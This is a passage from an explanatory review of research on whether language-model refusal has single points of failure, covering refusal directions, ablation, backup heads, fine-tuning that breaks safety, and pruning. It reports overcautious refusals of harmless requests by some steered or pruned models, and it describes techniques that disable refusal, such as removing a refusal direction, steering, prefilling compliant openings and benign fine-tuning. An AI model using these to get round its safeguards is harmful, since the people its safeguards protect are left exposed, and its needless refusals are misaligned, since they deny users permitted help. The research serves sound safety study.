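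To test how much refusal depended on vocabulary, the researchers took 150 harmful prompts and wrote a harmless partner for each that kept the sensitive words. A 7-billion-parameter model with standard reinforcement learning withstood 98.67% of the harmful prompts, but it also failed to help fully with 94.67% of the harmless ones. The researchers' modified training cut that failure rate to 32.67% and barely changed the result on harmful prompts. On other collections of harmless prompts, most of the improvement came from adding harmless training prompts that contained the sensitive words. Both accounts predict this, because a second cue becomes worth learning when relying on the first causes mistakes during training.

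The same experiments contain some evidence against a strict reading of premise 4. With the usual chat formatting, the standard model withstood 99.9% of harmful prompts from three benchmarks. Without it, the model still withstood 93.4%. Its refusals therefore depended partly on the formatting, but something else, probably the vocabulary, triggered most of them when the formatting was missing. Two superficial cues can back each other up even if neither has much to do with harm.

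### Safeguards in the first few words

A safeguard can also be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour mainly there, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a language model's tendency to continue a reply in the way it began. If a reply opens with an apology and "I can't", even a model without safety training assigns a high probability to the rest of a refusal. The later words therefore produce little error during training, so the model learns how to open a refusal but changes little in how it continues one.

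The mathematics resembles gradient starvation. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the learning signal for that token's score is 1 − p, so a token the model already predicts with 99% confidence yields only a hundredth of the maximum signal. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result. If the untrained model always gives the correct token a probability above 1 − ε beyond some position in the reply, the training signal from those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε). A limited number of small training steps then leaves the model's behaviour there almost unchanged.

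Real models do not meet this condition. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, as the explanation requires, but only to around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the factor √(2ε) is 1, so the theorem no longer implies any suppression. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing. This is fair, since much of the remaining error probably concerns how to word a refusal rather than whether to refuse. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the theorem does not cover these models.

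Where alignment is shallow, the opening of a reply is a single point of failure. If the model starts to comply for any reason, it continues much like a model with no safety training, and no independent safeguard later in the reply stops it.

### When simplicity favours robustness

All of these arguments assume that a backup is something extra, which a network will have only if something in training favors it. But singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, suggests that the robust solution is in some cases the simpler one.

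The theory describes a Bayesian learner. Instead of settling on one set of weights, such a learner assigns a probability to every possible set according to how well it fits the data. To compare two solutions, one adds up the probability in a small neighbourhood of each. The negative logarithm of that sum, up to a constant that is the same for both solutions, is the free energy, so the solution with the lower free energy is the more probable. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, give Watanabe's formula for it when the number of examples n is large:

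F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

L is the solution's average error on the examples, and λ is its learning coefficient. As in the two-part code, one term rewards accuracy and the other penalises complexity. Here λ measures complexity by how fast the set of good weights around the solution shrinks as the allowed error decreases, rather than by length.

In a model with one weight, w, whose best value is 0, an error that rises as w² stays below 0.0001 only between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error rises as w⁴ instead, it stays below 0.0001 between −0.1 and 0.1. The first range shrinks as the square root of the permitted error and the second as its fourth root, so the learning coefficients (λ) are 1/2 and 1/4. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so the difference of 1/4 in λ makes the flatter solution about 32 times as probable (e^(13.8/4)), although both solutions fit the data perfectly and each use one weight.

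The forum post *Simple versus Short* describes how a solution can become flatter by correcting its own errors. It uses the example of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. Each time the machine reads a certain symbol of the program, it misreads that symbol with a small probability w. The post examines how the chance of a wrong answer grows with w.

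The post's lemma concerns a program that still gives the right answer after any k misreadings of that symbol. A run with exactly j misreadings has a probability proportional to w^j, apart from the factors for correct readings. Only runs with more than k misreadings can end in a wrong answer, and the probability of each contains at least k + 1 factors of w. When w is small, the chance of a wrong answer is therefore far smaller than w, and the error is very flat around w = 0.

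For example, suppose the program reads a symbol three times and takes a majority vote. It goes wrong only if at least two readings fail, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. With w = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for a single reading.

Murfet and Troiani state the result for several symbols at once. Let d be the number of separate misreadings that can occur, and let the program correct every combination of C or fewer. Then

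λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

The 2 appears because the error behaves like the square of the chance of a wrong answer. For four small designs, the bound gives the following results, assuming the voting or combining step never fails.

| Design | d | C | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol, one reading | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One symbol, three readings, majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two symbols, either one suffices | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
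| Three symbols, majority vote | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |

The most economical design in the table, which reads one symbol three times, gives no protection against ablation. Repeated reading corrects an occasional error, but if someone changes the symbol itself, all three readings are wrong. Only the designs with separate copies would survive that. On this measure, two copies, either of which suffices, have the same bound as one unprotected symbol, whereas description length would count both. At least to a first approximation, the theory therefore removes the objection to a true backup, but it doesn't predict strong pressure towards one.

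Murfet and Troiani also work through a tiny machine that decides whether a string contains the letter A. When it runs for two steps on six short strings, 24 of the 30 possible misreadings cannot change the answer by themselves. Some are harmless only because the machine never uses those instructions on these inputs, but at least one is harmless because of an unplanned backup. If the machine reads an A and wrongly overwrites it with a B, a different instruction still keeps the machine in the "accept" state, and the answer changes only if that instruction fails too. The error can therefore stay flat either because a part is idle or because it is protected, and the learning coefficient does not distinguish the two.

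The bound covers only a chosen set of misreadings, and it doesn't apply to the learning coefficient once every part of the program can fail. For example, no later step can correct an error in the machine's last step. The correction mechanism can also fail, and adding it may raise the coefficient. More importantly, the result concerns Bayesian learning of noisy Turing machine programs. As *Simple versus Short* acknowledges, nobody knows whether gradient descent on a neural network favors error correction. The post suggests the "backup heads" that researchers have found in transformers as one place to look.

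### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that makes parts of a network fail. At each training step, it turns off a random subset of neurons, typically between a tenth and a half. All neurons are on when the finished network is in use. A network that depended on one neuron would often make mistakes during training, so dropout pushes it to spread information over many.

In the example with two cues, dropout would help if it switched off a whole cue. Without the stronger cue, the margin drops from 5 to 0.5, and the learning signal for the weaker cue rises from 0.7% of its maximum to 38%. But dropout switches off individual neurons, so a cue carried by hundreds of them survives. This may be why dropout was among the methods that failed to make Pezeshki and colleagues' network use its second coordinate. Dropout encourages several copies of what the network already uses, and because these backups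 are similar, an unusual input can make them all fail at once.

Developers now mostly pretrain large language models without dropout. The original transformer used it, but Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, without it, and the code Meta released for its Llama models contains none. Dropout was meant to stop networks from memorising examples they saw many times, which is less of a concern when a model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Companies rarely publish such details about their newest models.

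### What happens when researchers remove a part

Wang and colleagues found the first backup heads in 2022, in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Heads are the units that make up an attention layer. Given the text "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" into the prediction. When the researchers removed those heads, others that had contributed little began to supply the name.

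McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw the same thing on a larger scale. When they removed whole attention layers from a model as it recalled facts, another attention layer compensated by increasing its contribution. This puzzled them because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so the capacity to recover from such a loss "appears to be a waste of parameters", and it should not exist if the bit-counting account is right.

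Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how complete the repair is. They removed single heads from models of several families and tested the models on ordinary text instead of one special task. They calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower that score by the same amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

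Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. The same head could recover almost fully on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes removing it improved the prediction. Some of the repair also came from rescaling rather than from a second mechanism. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the other contributions to the score grow. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the smaller divisor raises to about 14.79. The score falls by about 0.21 instead of 0.5, so more than half of the loss disappears even though no other part of the network has done anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate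 that this effect may account for about 30% of the repair they measured.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) casts doubt on much of the rest. The researchers tested whether the compensating parts really switch on when another part fails. They had four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge statements as true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that the task relied on heavily. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, rather than just deleting the neurons, going from its normal value (a dose of +1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). At each dose, they measured how much a later part of the network contributed to the right answer.

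A standby backup would do nothing until the signal became weak, and then start to contribute. Most of the parts they tested behaved differently. Their contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 parts, and negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal even in the undamaged model. Removing the core also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, where researchers first saw backup heads, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

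An invented example shows why this matters for premise 4. Suppose a core contributes 4 to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing the core takes away its 4 but also eliminates the counterweight's −1, so the total falls to 0. Someone who expected a fall of 4 and saw a fall of 3 would report that the network had repaired a quarter of the damage, even though the behaviour had gone completely. The measure of a backup is "own", the contribution that remains when the core's signal is neutral.

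The same experiment also provides better evidence of redundancy than the repair does. When Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons to the values for the opposite answer, the total effect in favour of the right answer fell by 53% to 57%, depending on the model. In Llama-3-8B, where the core was a single neuron, it fell from 7.78 to 3.67. The effect was highly concentrated, since one neuron out of hundreds of thousands was responsible for about half of it. But even with that neuron set to favour the wrong answer, the rest of the network still favoured the right one on average. The rest of the network was already contributing to the right answer, rather than acting as a backup that starts only when the core fails.

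### Do any of these backups protect safety behaviour?

These experiments tested name-copying, factual recall, true-or-false judgements and the prediction of ordinary text, which all rely on abilities that models acquire in pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in versions of their models that had not been through instruction training, so pretraining evidently produced them. None of the experiments removed part of a model to see whether it would still refuse harmful requests.

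The difference in scale may be important. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so even a rare failure can occur often enough for the model to learn a second route to the right answer. Text also offers many cues of similar strength to most facts, and learning one of them does not stop the model from learning the others. Alignment training is less likely to produce a backup because it has far fewer examples, nearly identical target answers and, in the cases that Liu and colleagues studied, one or two easy cues that account for almost everything.

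A model might therefore learn several independent ways in pretraining to recognise a dangerous request, but have only one connection from that recognition to a refusal. It would then have backups for recognising danger but none for the connection, which is the part that fails. Coalson and Hong found that removing one direction disabled refusal in four models, which fits this explanation but does not show where the redundancy ends.

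## Is refusal controlled by one internal signal?

Researchers understand the internal workings of refusal better than those of any other safeguard, so it is a natural place to look for a bottleneck. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers have since found further directions, a separate signal for recognising harm, and a partly independent route through written reasoning. Whether having several parts protects a model depends on how they are connected.

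### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction as in the toy example, by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They measured the activations at the fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply, when the model has processed the whole request but not yet started its reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave a candidate direction. They kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. Removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and little else changed.

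Removing this direction made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. Removing the direction barely changed ordinary abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9% before. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, where scores consistently dropped by a few points.

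This comes close to a single point of failure. But Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effects, so the result is what they call an existence proof: it shows that such a direction exists but doesn't rule out others. They also say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions instead of computing them from averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until it had the effects that Arditi and colleagues had selected for. Then they looked for whole regions of such directions, and in three families of models they found cones with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all directions

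r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular to one another. With n = 2, it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. Directions sampled from inside the cones affected refusal, though more of them worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on only one signal, along a direction v, and b₁ and b₂ both lie at 45° to v. Removing either one then halves the signal along v, which may be enough to stop a refusal. Later computation in the network can link even perpendicular directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the mean-difference direction, yet removing either one weakened the other in later layers, so the two could be successive stages of one process.

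They therefore set a stricter condition: two directions count as independent if removing either one leaves the activations just as well aligned with the other, at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it. Removing one of these alone had less effect than removing the mean-difference direction, and in one case led to harmful answers to about 36% of requests. But in Gemma 2 2B, the share of harmful answers rose with each additional independent direction the researchers removed, and removing four produced a higher share than removing the mean-difference direction. So refusal draws on several signals, and there may be others that this search could not find because it optimised every direction towards the same target answers.

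Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. The others include requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a human being, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that it wrongly refuses.

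They compared the directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 indicates a strong similarity. But the directions are still far from identical. At a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction from another leaves 87% of the second one's length.

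The resemblance seems to come from shared components. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features. They found a small core of features that were active across the categories and a long tail of others active in only a few, such as one for legal disclaimers. Adding almost any of the eleven directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed in wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

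On a common pool of requests that each model had refused, removing the general safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of the refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories did so for 70% to 87%. Geometry explains part of this gap. If eleven directions all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of √(6/11), or 0.74, with each of them. Removing the average therefore removes 55% of each direction's squared length, while removing any single direction removes only 25% of that of each of the others. Even so, the low figures are hard to reconcile with another statement by Joad and colleagues, that safety refusals collapsed when they removed the safety direction.

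The direction that Arditi and colleagues found was also an average of this kind, because they drew their harmful requests from four different collections. The phrase "a single direction" is therefore slightly misleading. Subtracting that direction is enough to disable refusal, but it represents what many different refusals have in common.

### Series, parallel and sums

Refusal signals need not be strictly in series or in parallel, because signals in a neural network add together. Suppose five signals each contribute 2 when a request is harmful, for a total of 10, and the model refuses if the total reaches some threshold.

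| Threshold for refusing | Signals that can fail safely | Equivalent wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Series: all five must work |
| 6 | 2 | In between |
| 2 | 4 | Parallel: any one is enough |

In all three cases, raising just one signal by 10 would make the model refuse a harmless request, so researchers cannot distinguish the cases by adding a direction.

Coalson and Hong ran the removal test on four models, using 200 harmful requests. They tried both the mean-difference direction and one found by the search method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

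| Model | Harmful answers, intact | Mean-difference direction removed | Searched direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% |

In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, any other refusal directions did almost nothing to prevent harmful answers once one was removed. The results are less clear for the other two models, where between a third and just over half of the requests still got no harmful answer. Some of those replies may have been refusals produced by other signals and others may have been useless answers, but the measure does not distinguish the two.

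Joad and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, and found that removing the safety direction turned only 14% of refusals into answers. This figure is not directly comparable to that of Coalson and Hong, who counted harmful answers to harmful requests. Joad and colleagues counted any reply that was no longer a refusal, and their requests seem to include some refused for reasons other than safety. They also used a different direction, estimated from 32 prompts of each kind in one category. A poorly chosen direction probably makes a model look more redundant than it is.

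Failures caused by text alone point to the same bottleneck. Coalson and Hong tested six very different styles of adversarial prompt, written to get round refusal. All six substantially reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. In a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, one of these attacks produced harmful answers to 82% of requests. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its reply reduced this to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. This is limited evidence for a bottleneck, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse almost anything.

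Most of these results fit a picture in which refusal depends on a sum of one large term and several small ones, and the total is only a little above the threshold. Removing the large term stops most refusals, while removing a small one stops only those that were already close to the threshold. This would explain why the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found had weaker effects that added up. These directions are evidence against a single mechanism, but they aren't parallel backups, because removing only a backup would have no effect.

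The number of refusal directions is weak evidence of redundancy, even when comparing versions of the same model. While developing a training method, Coalson and Hong produced two versions of Llama 3 8B, each with ten identified refusal directions. In both versions, five of the ten directions each cut compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added alone. But when the researchers removed all ten together, one version gave harmful answers to 97% of harmful requests and the other to 1%.

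### Different neurons, same refusal

A result about neurons seems at first to show much more redundancy. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used two standard methods to score every neuron (their term for one output of a weight matrix) by how strongly it pushed a model towards complying with harmful requests in particular. They then compared the top 1% from each method. Of all the neurons in either set, only 3% to 6% were in both, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance.

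Yet silencing the neurons that either method picked made models refuse more. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of hateful requests rose from 49% to more than 80%, while the model still refused no more than 8% of the matched harmless requests. When the researchers instead silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, refusal of hateful requests averaged only 27%. Silencing the selected neurons also lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics by 22 to 34 points and made it refuse many more harmless requests designed to look harmful.

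Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace", but they explicitly make no claim that any set of neurons is necessary for it. The neurons they silenced promoted compliance, so the experiment shows that there are many ways to make a model refuse, not that a model has many ways to keep refusing when something breaks. Compliance with harmful requests failed whichever set they silenced, so it looks like the fragile behaviour in this experiment.

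The neuron sets are also relevant to premise 2 because they differed by subject. In Qwen3-8B, the sets for hate and crime overlapped by 45%, and those for medical and legal advice by 29%. The overlap between any set in the first pair and any set in the second was at most 13%. Like the eleven directions, these results suggest that the mechanism for refusal is partly shared across kinds of harm.

Most of the disagreement over whether refusal has one mechanism or many therefore comes from asking different questions. Many directions and sets of neurons are sufficient to cause refusal, but far fewer are necessary for it, and in some models one direction accounts for most of the behavior.

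### Recognising harm without refusing

If refusal has a bottleneck, it may lie between recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found two separable signals in 2025. One, at the end of the user's request, tracks whether the request is harmful, and the other, at the tokens that follow, controls refusal. Some adversarial prompts suppress the refusal signal but not the harm signal, so the model answers a request that it still represents as harmful.

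Recognition also seems to be less unified than refusal. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three models in eight languages. For every language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets, so two sets of five with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11.

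In the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the harm features for Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.52. English's overlap with any other language never exceeded 0.125 in those layers, and it stayed below 0.05 in the other two models. The low overlap with English is surprising because researchers usually try to transfer safety from English to other languages. However, five features per layer is a coarse sample, and the researchers selected them for their predictive value rather than by testing whether refusal depends on them.

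Wang and colleagues, whom Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite, found that a refusal direction extracted from English does carry over to other languages. Both findings can be true if the detectors differ between languages but feed one shared refusal signal. In that case, a failure of the shared signal would undo refusal in every language.

### Losing refusal without an attacker

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on examples from their own field, and this routine work can also break refusal by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on 100 harmless instruction-following examples. On a standard set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Versions with additional safety training gave no harmful answers at first, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples,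 they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests.

One earlier explanation was that a few unusual examples pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this on the Llama model by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least. More than half of the answers were still harmful in every version, so conflict may worsen the damage but isn't required for it.

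The damage extended beyond refusal. The Llama model's MMLU score fell from 69% to 55%, although Qwen's fell only from 74% to 70%. For Llama at least, this does not fit the definition of a single point of failure, in which everything else keeps working.

The researchers calculated which words the activations at each layer would make most likely if the model had to answer at that point. In the version of Llama with the most safety training, support for words of refusal still grew through the later layers after fine-tuning, but support for words of compliance now grew earlier and ended higher. Fine-tuning had outweighed the refusal signal without removing it, as would happen if refusal depended on a sum that was only just above a threshold.

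Refusal was similarly easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. Starting the reply with an apology reduced them from 60% to 2% in the version of Llama with the most safety training, and from 86% to 35% in a version with less. A fixed apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, and ten examples contain very little, so most of the model's knowledge about harm must have survived the fine-tuning.

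Guo and colleagues also transplanted activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Transplanting the final layer's activations restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing words, and they conclude that the fault lies mainly in that layer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final layer's activations almost entirely determine the next word, so transplanting them would restore the refusal wherever the fault had arisen. The preserved refusal signal and the easy recovery are better reasons to think that the damage broke the link between recognising harm and refusing, and left the recognition intact.

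### Text as a second route

Some evidence suggests that refusal has real backups. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Prakash and colleagues found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. If Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B have such features, the features were too weak to preserve refusal in the one-direction test. A more promising backup is text that the model can read while it writes its answer.

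Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text supports refusal. They used a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model's activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
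|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Under steering, the model refused 61 of the 100 requests with the original reasoning in place and 30 with no reasoning, so the reasoning text served as a partial backup. But reasoning written under steering led the model to answer 48 of the requests even after the steering had stopped.

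Yang and colleagues describe the activations and the reasoning as parallel signals, but the reasoning can only compensate for a fault if the model wrote it before the fault occurred. In normal use, a model with a damaged refusal signal would write its reasoning with the damage already present, as in the condition where it answered 94% of the requests. One failure can therefore disable both signals, even though they are different in kind. The researchers studied only one model and did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered.

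A fault inside the model cannot change the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests without Meta's standard instructions, which include explicit safety guidelines, and to 23% with them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63% and 4%. So with safety instructions, these models could still decline most harmful requests without the direction that supposedly controls refusal. The Qwen models, whose standard instructions are minimal, showed no such protection. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording of the instructions does not fully explain the difference, and that the model families may respond differently to such instructions.

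## Does alignment training gather harmful behaviour into few weights?

The weights a model uses to write a harmful answer may differ from those that control refusal. In the pruning study mentioned earlier, Orgad and colleagues found that harmful output in aligned chat models depends on a very small set of weights, and that this set is largely the same for different kinds of harm.

### Choosing which weights to remove

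The researchers took 412 harmful requests and had a copy of each model, with its refusal disabled, answer them. They then measured the loss L on each answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. For every weight w they computed

score = w × (slope of L with respect to w)

and averaged it over the answers. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w times the slope, which is the score with its sign reversed. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and so makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with positive scores hold the harmful answer back, and the researchers left those in place.

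Many weights with strongly negative scores are simply needed to write English. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, in order to protect any weight with a large influence. They removed only the difference between the two lists:

removed = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for ordinary answers)

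In Llama 3.1 8B, the candidate list held 0.004% of the weights (q) and the protected list held 0.07% (p), more than 17 times as many. The researchers chose p and q by trying many values on a separate set of requests, looking for a large drop in harmful output with little loss of accuracy. The result shows that such a set of weights exists, just as Arditi and colleagues showed that a refusal direction exists, but other sets may work equally well.

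The score can also miss weights that back each other up, which matters for premise 4. It estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place, so two such weights can both get low scores. The method is therefore best at finding the parts of a mechanism that have no backup.

### What the pruned models could still write

The main tests used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, with requests from a different collection about malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail, so a reply that neither refused nor helped scored low. Intact models refuse most such requests, which could hide a change in what they can write. The researchers therefore also tested the models with refusal disabled, with the first words of a compliant answer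 supplied, and with both.

Pruning removed only five to ten of every million weights, and the models' harmful output dropped in all these conditions. When the researchers supplied compliant opening words, the pruned models went back to refusing. When the models could not refuse, they often answered harmful requests with endless repetition or nonsense.

The size of the drop depends on the test. On unused requests from the collection used to find the weights, with refusal disabled and the opening supplied, pruning cut harmfulness by 82% to 95% and lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by at most five points. On the new collection, the same treatment reduced harmfulness by less. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). These weights clearly matter for other kinds of requests, but the largest model could still write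 much harmful text without them.

Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and for position in the network, changed neither harmful output nor ordinary ability. Keeping the top-ranked weights and removing the next-ranked ones reduced harmful output, but by less than removing the top-ranked ones did.

Pruning left general ability mostly intact. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen 14B, and the largest loss was in following instructions. Some of that loss came from excessive caution. Llama refused 2.3% of a set of harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70.1% after. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14B model began 73% of its replies with an apology. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that the pruned weights are closely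 tied to subjects that models have learned to refuse.

To check whether this method can cleanly remove any ability, the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge instead. Harmful output fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models, so the method does not cleanly separate every ability it targets. But factual recall is very broad, and an ability about as narrow as producing harmful answers, such as writing recipes, might be a fairer comparison.

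### Shared across harms, spread across layers

To test whether different kinds of harmful output depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one kind of harm and measured the effect of removing them on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds. For example, when they tested malware weights on privacy violations, they did not use requests for malware that steals personal data to select those weights. Removing weights selected from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the effect carried over strongly between almost all pairs of harms. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped substantially with one another, but hardly at all with the set for trivia questions.

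This supports premise 2 for the production of harmful text. The results on refusal support the premise less strongly, because the directions and neuron sets differed between kinds of request.

A small set of weights can still be scattered across a network, so the researchers tested whether pruning weights within a short run of blocks, each an attention layer plus an MLP layer, would have the same effect as pruning across the whole model. For refusal, five to seven consecutive blocks were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model. For harmful output, a quarter of the blocks was not enough in any model, and half was enough in Llama but not in the Qwen models. Refusal therefore seems to be controlled at one stage of the computation, while harmful output depends on a few weights in many places.

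### Before and after alignment training

Orgad and colleagues attribute this arrangement to alignment training and call the effect mechanistic compression. They use "compression" in a narrower sense than in premise 1, to mean that harmful output comes to depend on fewer weights that are easier to separate from the rest. Nobody has measured whether the model's description also becomes shorter. Alignment training could instead weaken most of the routes to a harmful answer and leave only a few intact, in which case the harmful ability has lost its backups rather than become better organised.

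To measure separability, the researchers pruned each model by varying amounts and recorded how much they could reduce harmful output before TriviaQA accuracy dropped by more than five points. In these tests, they supplied the start of a compliant answer but did not disable the model's refusals.

| Model | Cut in harmful output, pretrained version | Cut, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
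| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |

Llama fits the account well. The Qwen models barely differ before and after alignment training. Orgad and colleagues note that the pretrained versions already refuse some requests, and infer that they have probably seen alignment data. That is plausible, but it means these models provide little independent evidence. Mistral's chat version was trained to follow instructions, without explicit safety training. Its 65.5% came mostly from increased refusal, and with refusal disabled the figure was 12.2%.

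Olmo 3 7B can be studied more closely because its developers published versions from every stage of training. The model was pretrained, then trained further on selected text and extended to handle longer documents. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate approved answers, and preference optimisation, which used pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

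| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | Cut, refusal working | Cut, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Further training on selected text | 46.4% | not tested |
| Extension to longer documents | 70.4% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The right-hand column is more informative because refusal cannot account for those reductions. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more. It also impaired the writing of harmful answers, but only after preference optimisation. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate refusals, whereas preference optimisation also makes the rejected answers less likely, and some of those may be harmful. The apparent decline in the last row disappears if one allows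 a ten-point loss in accuracy, where the last two stages reach 94.1% and 95.6%.

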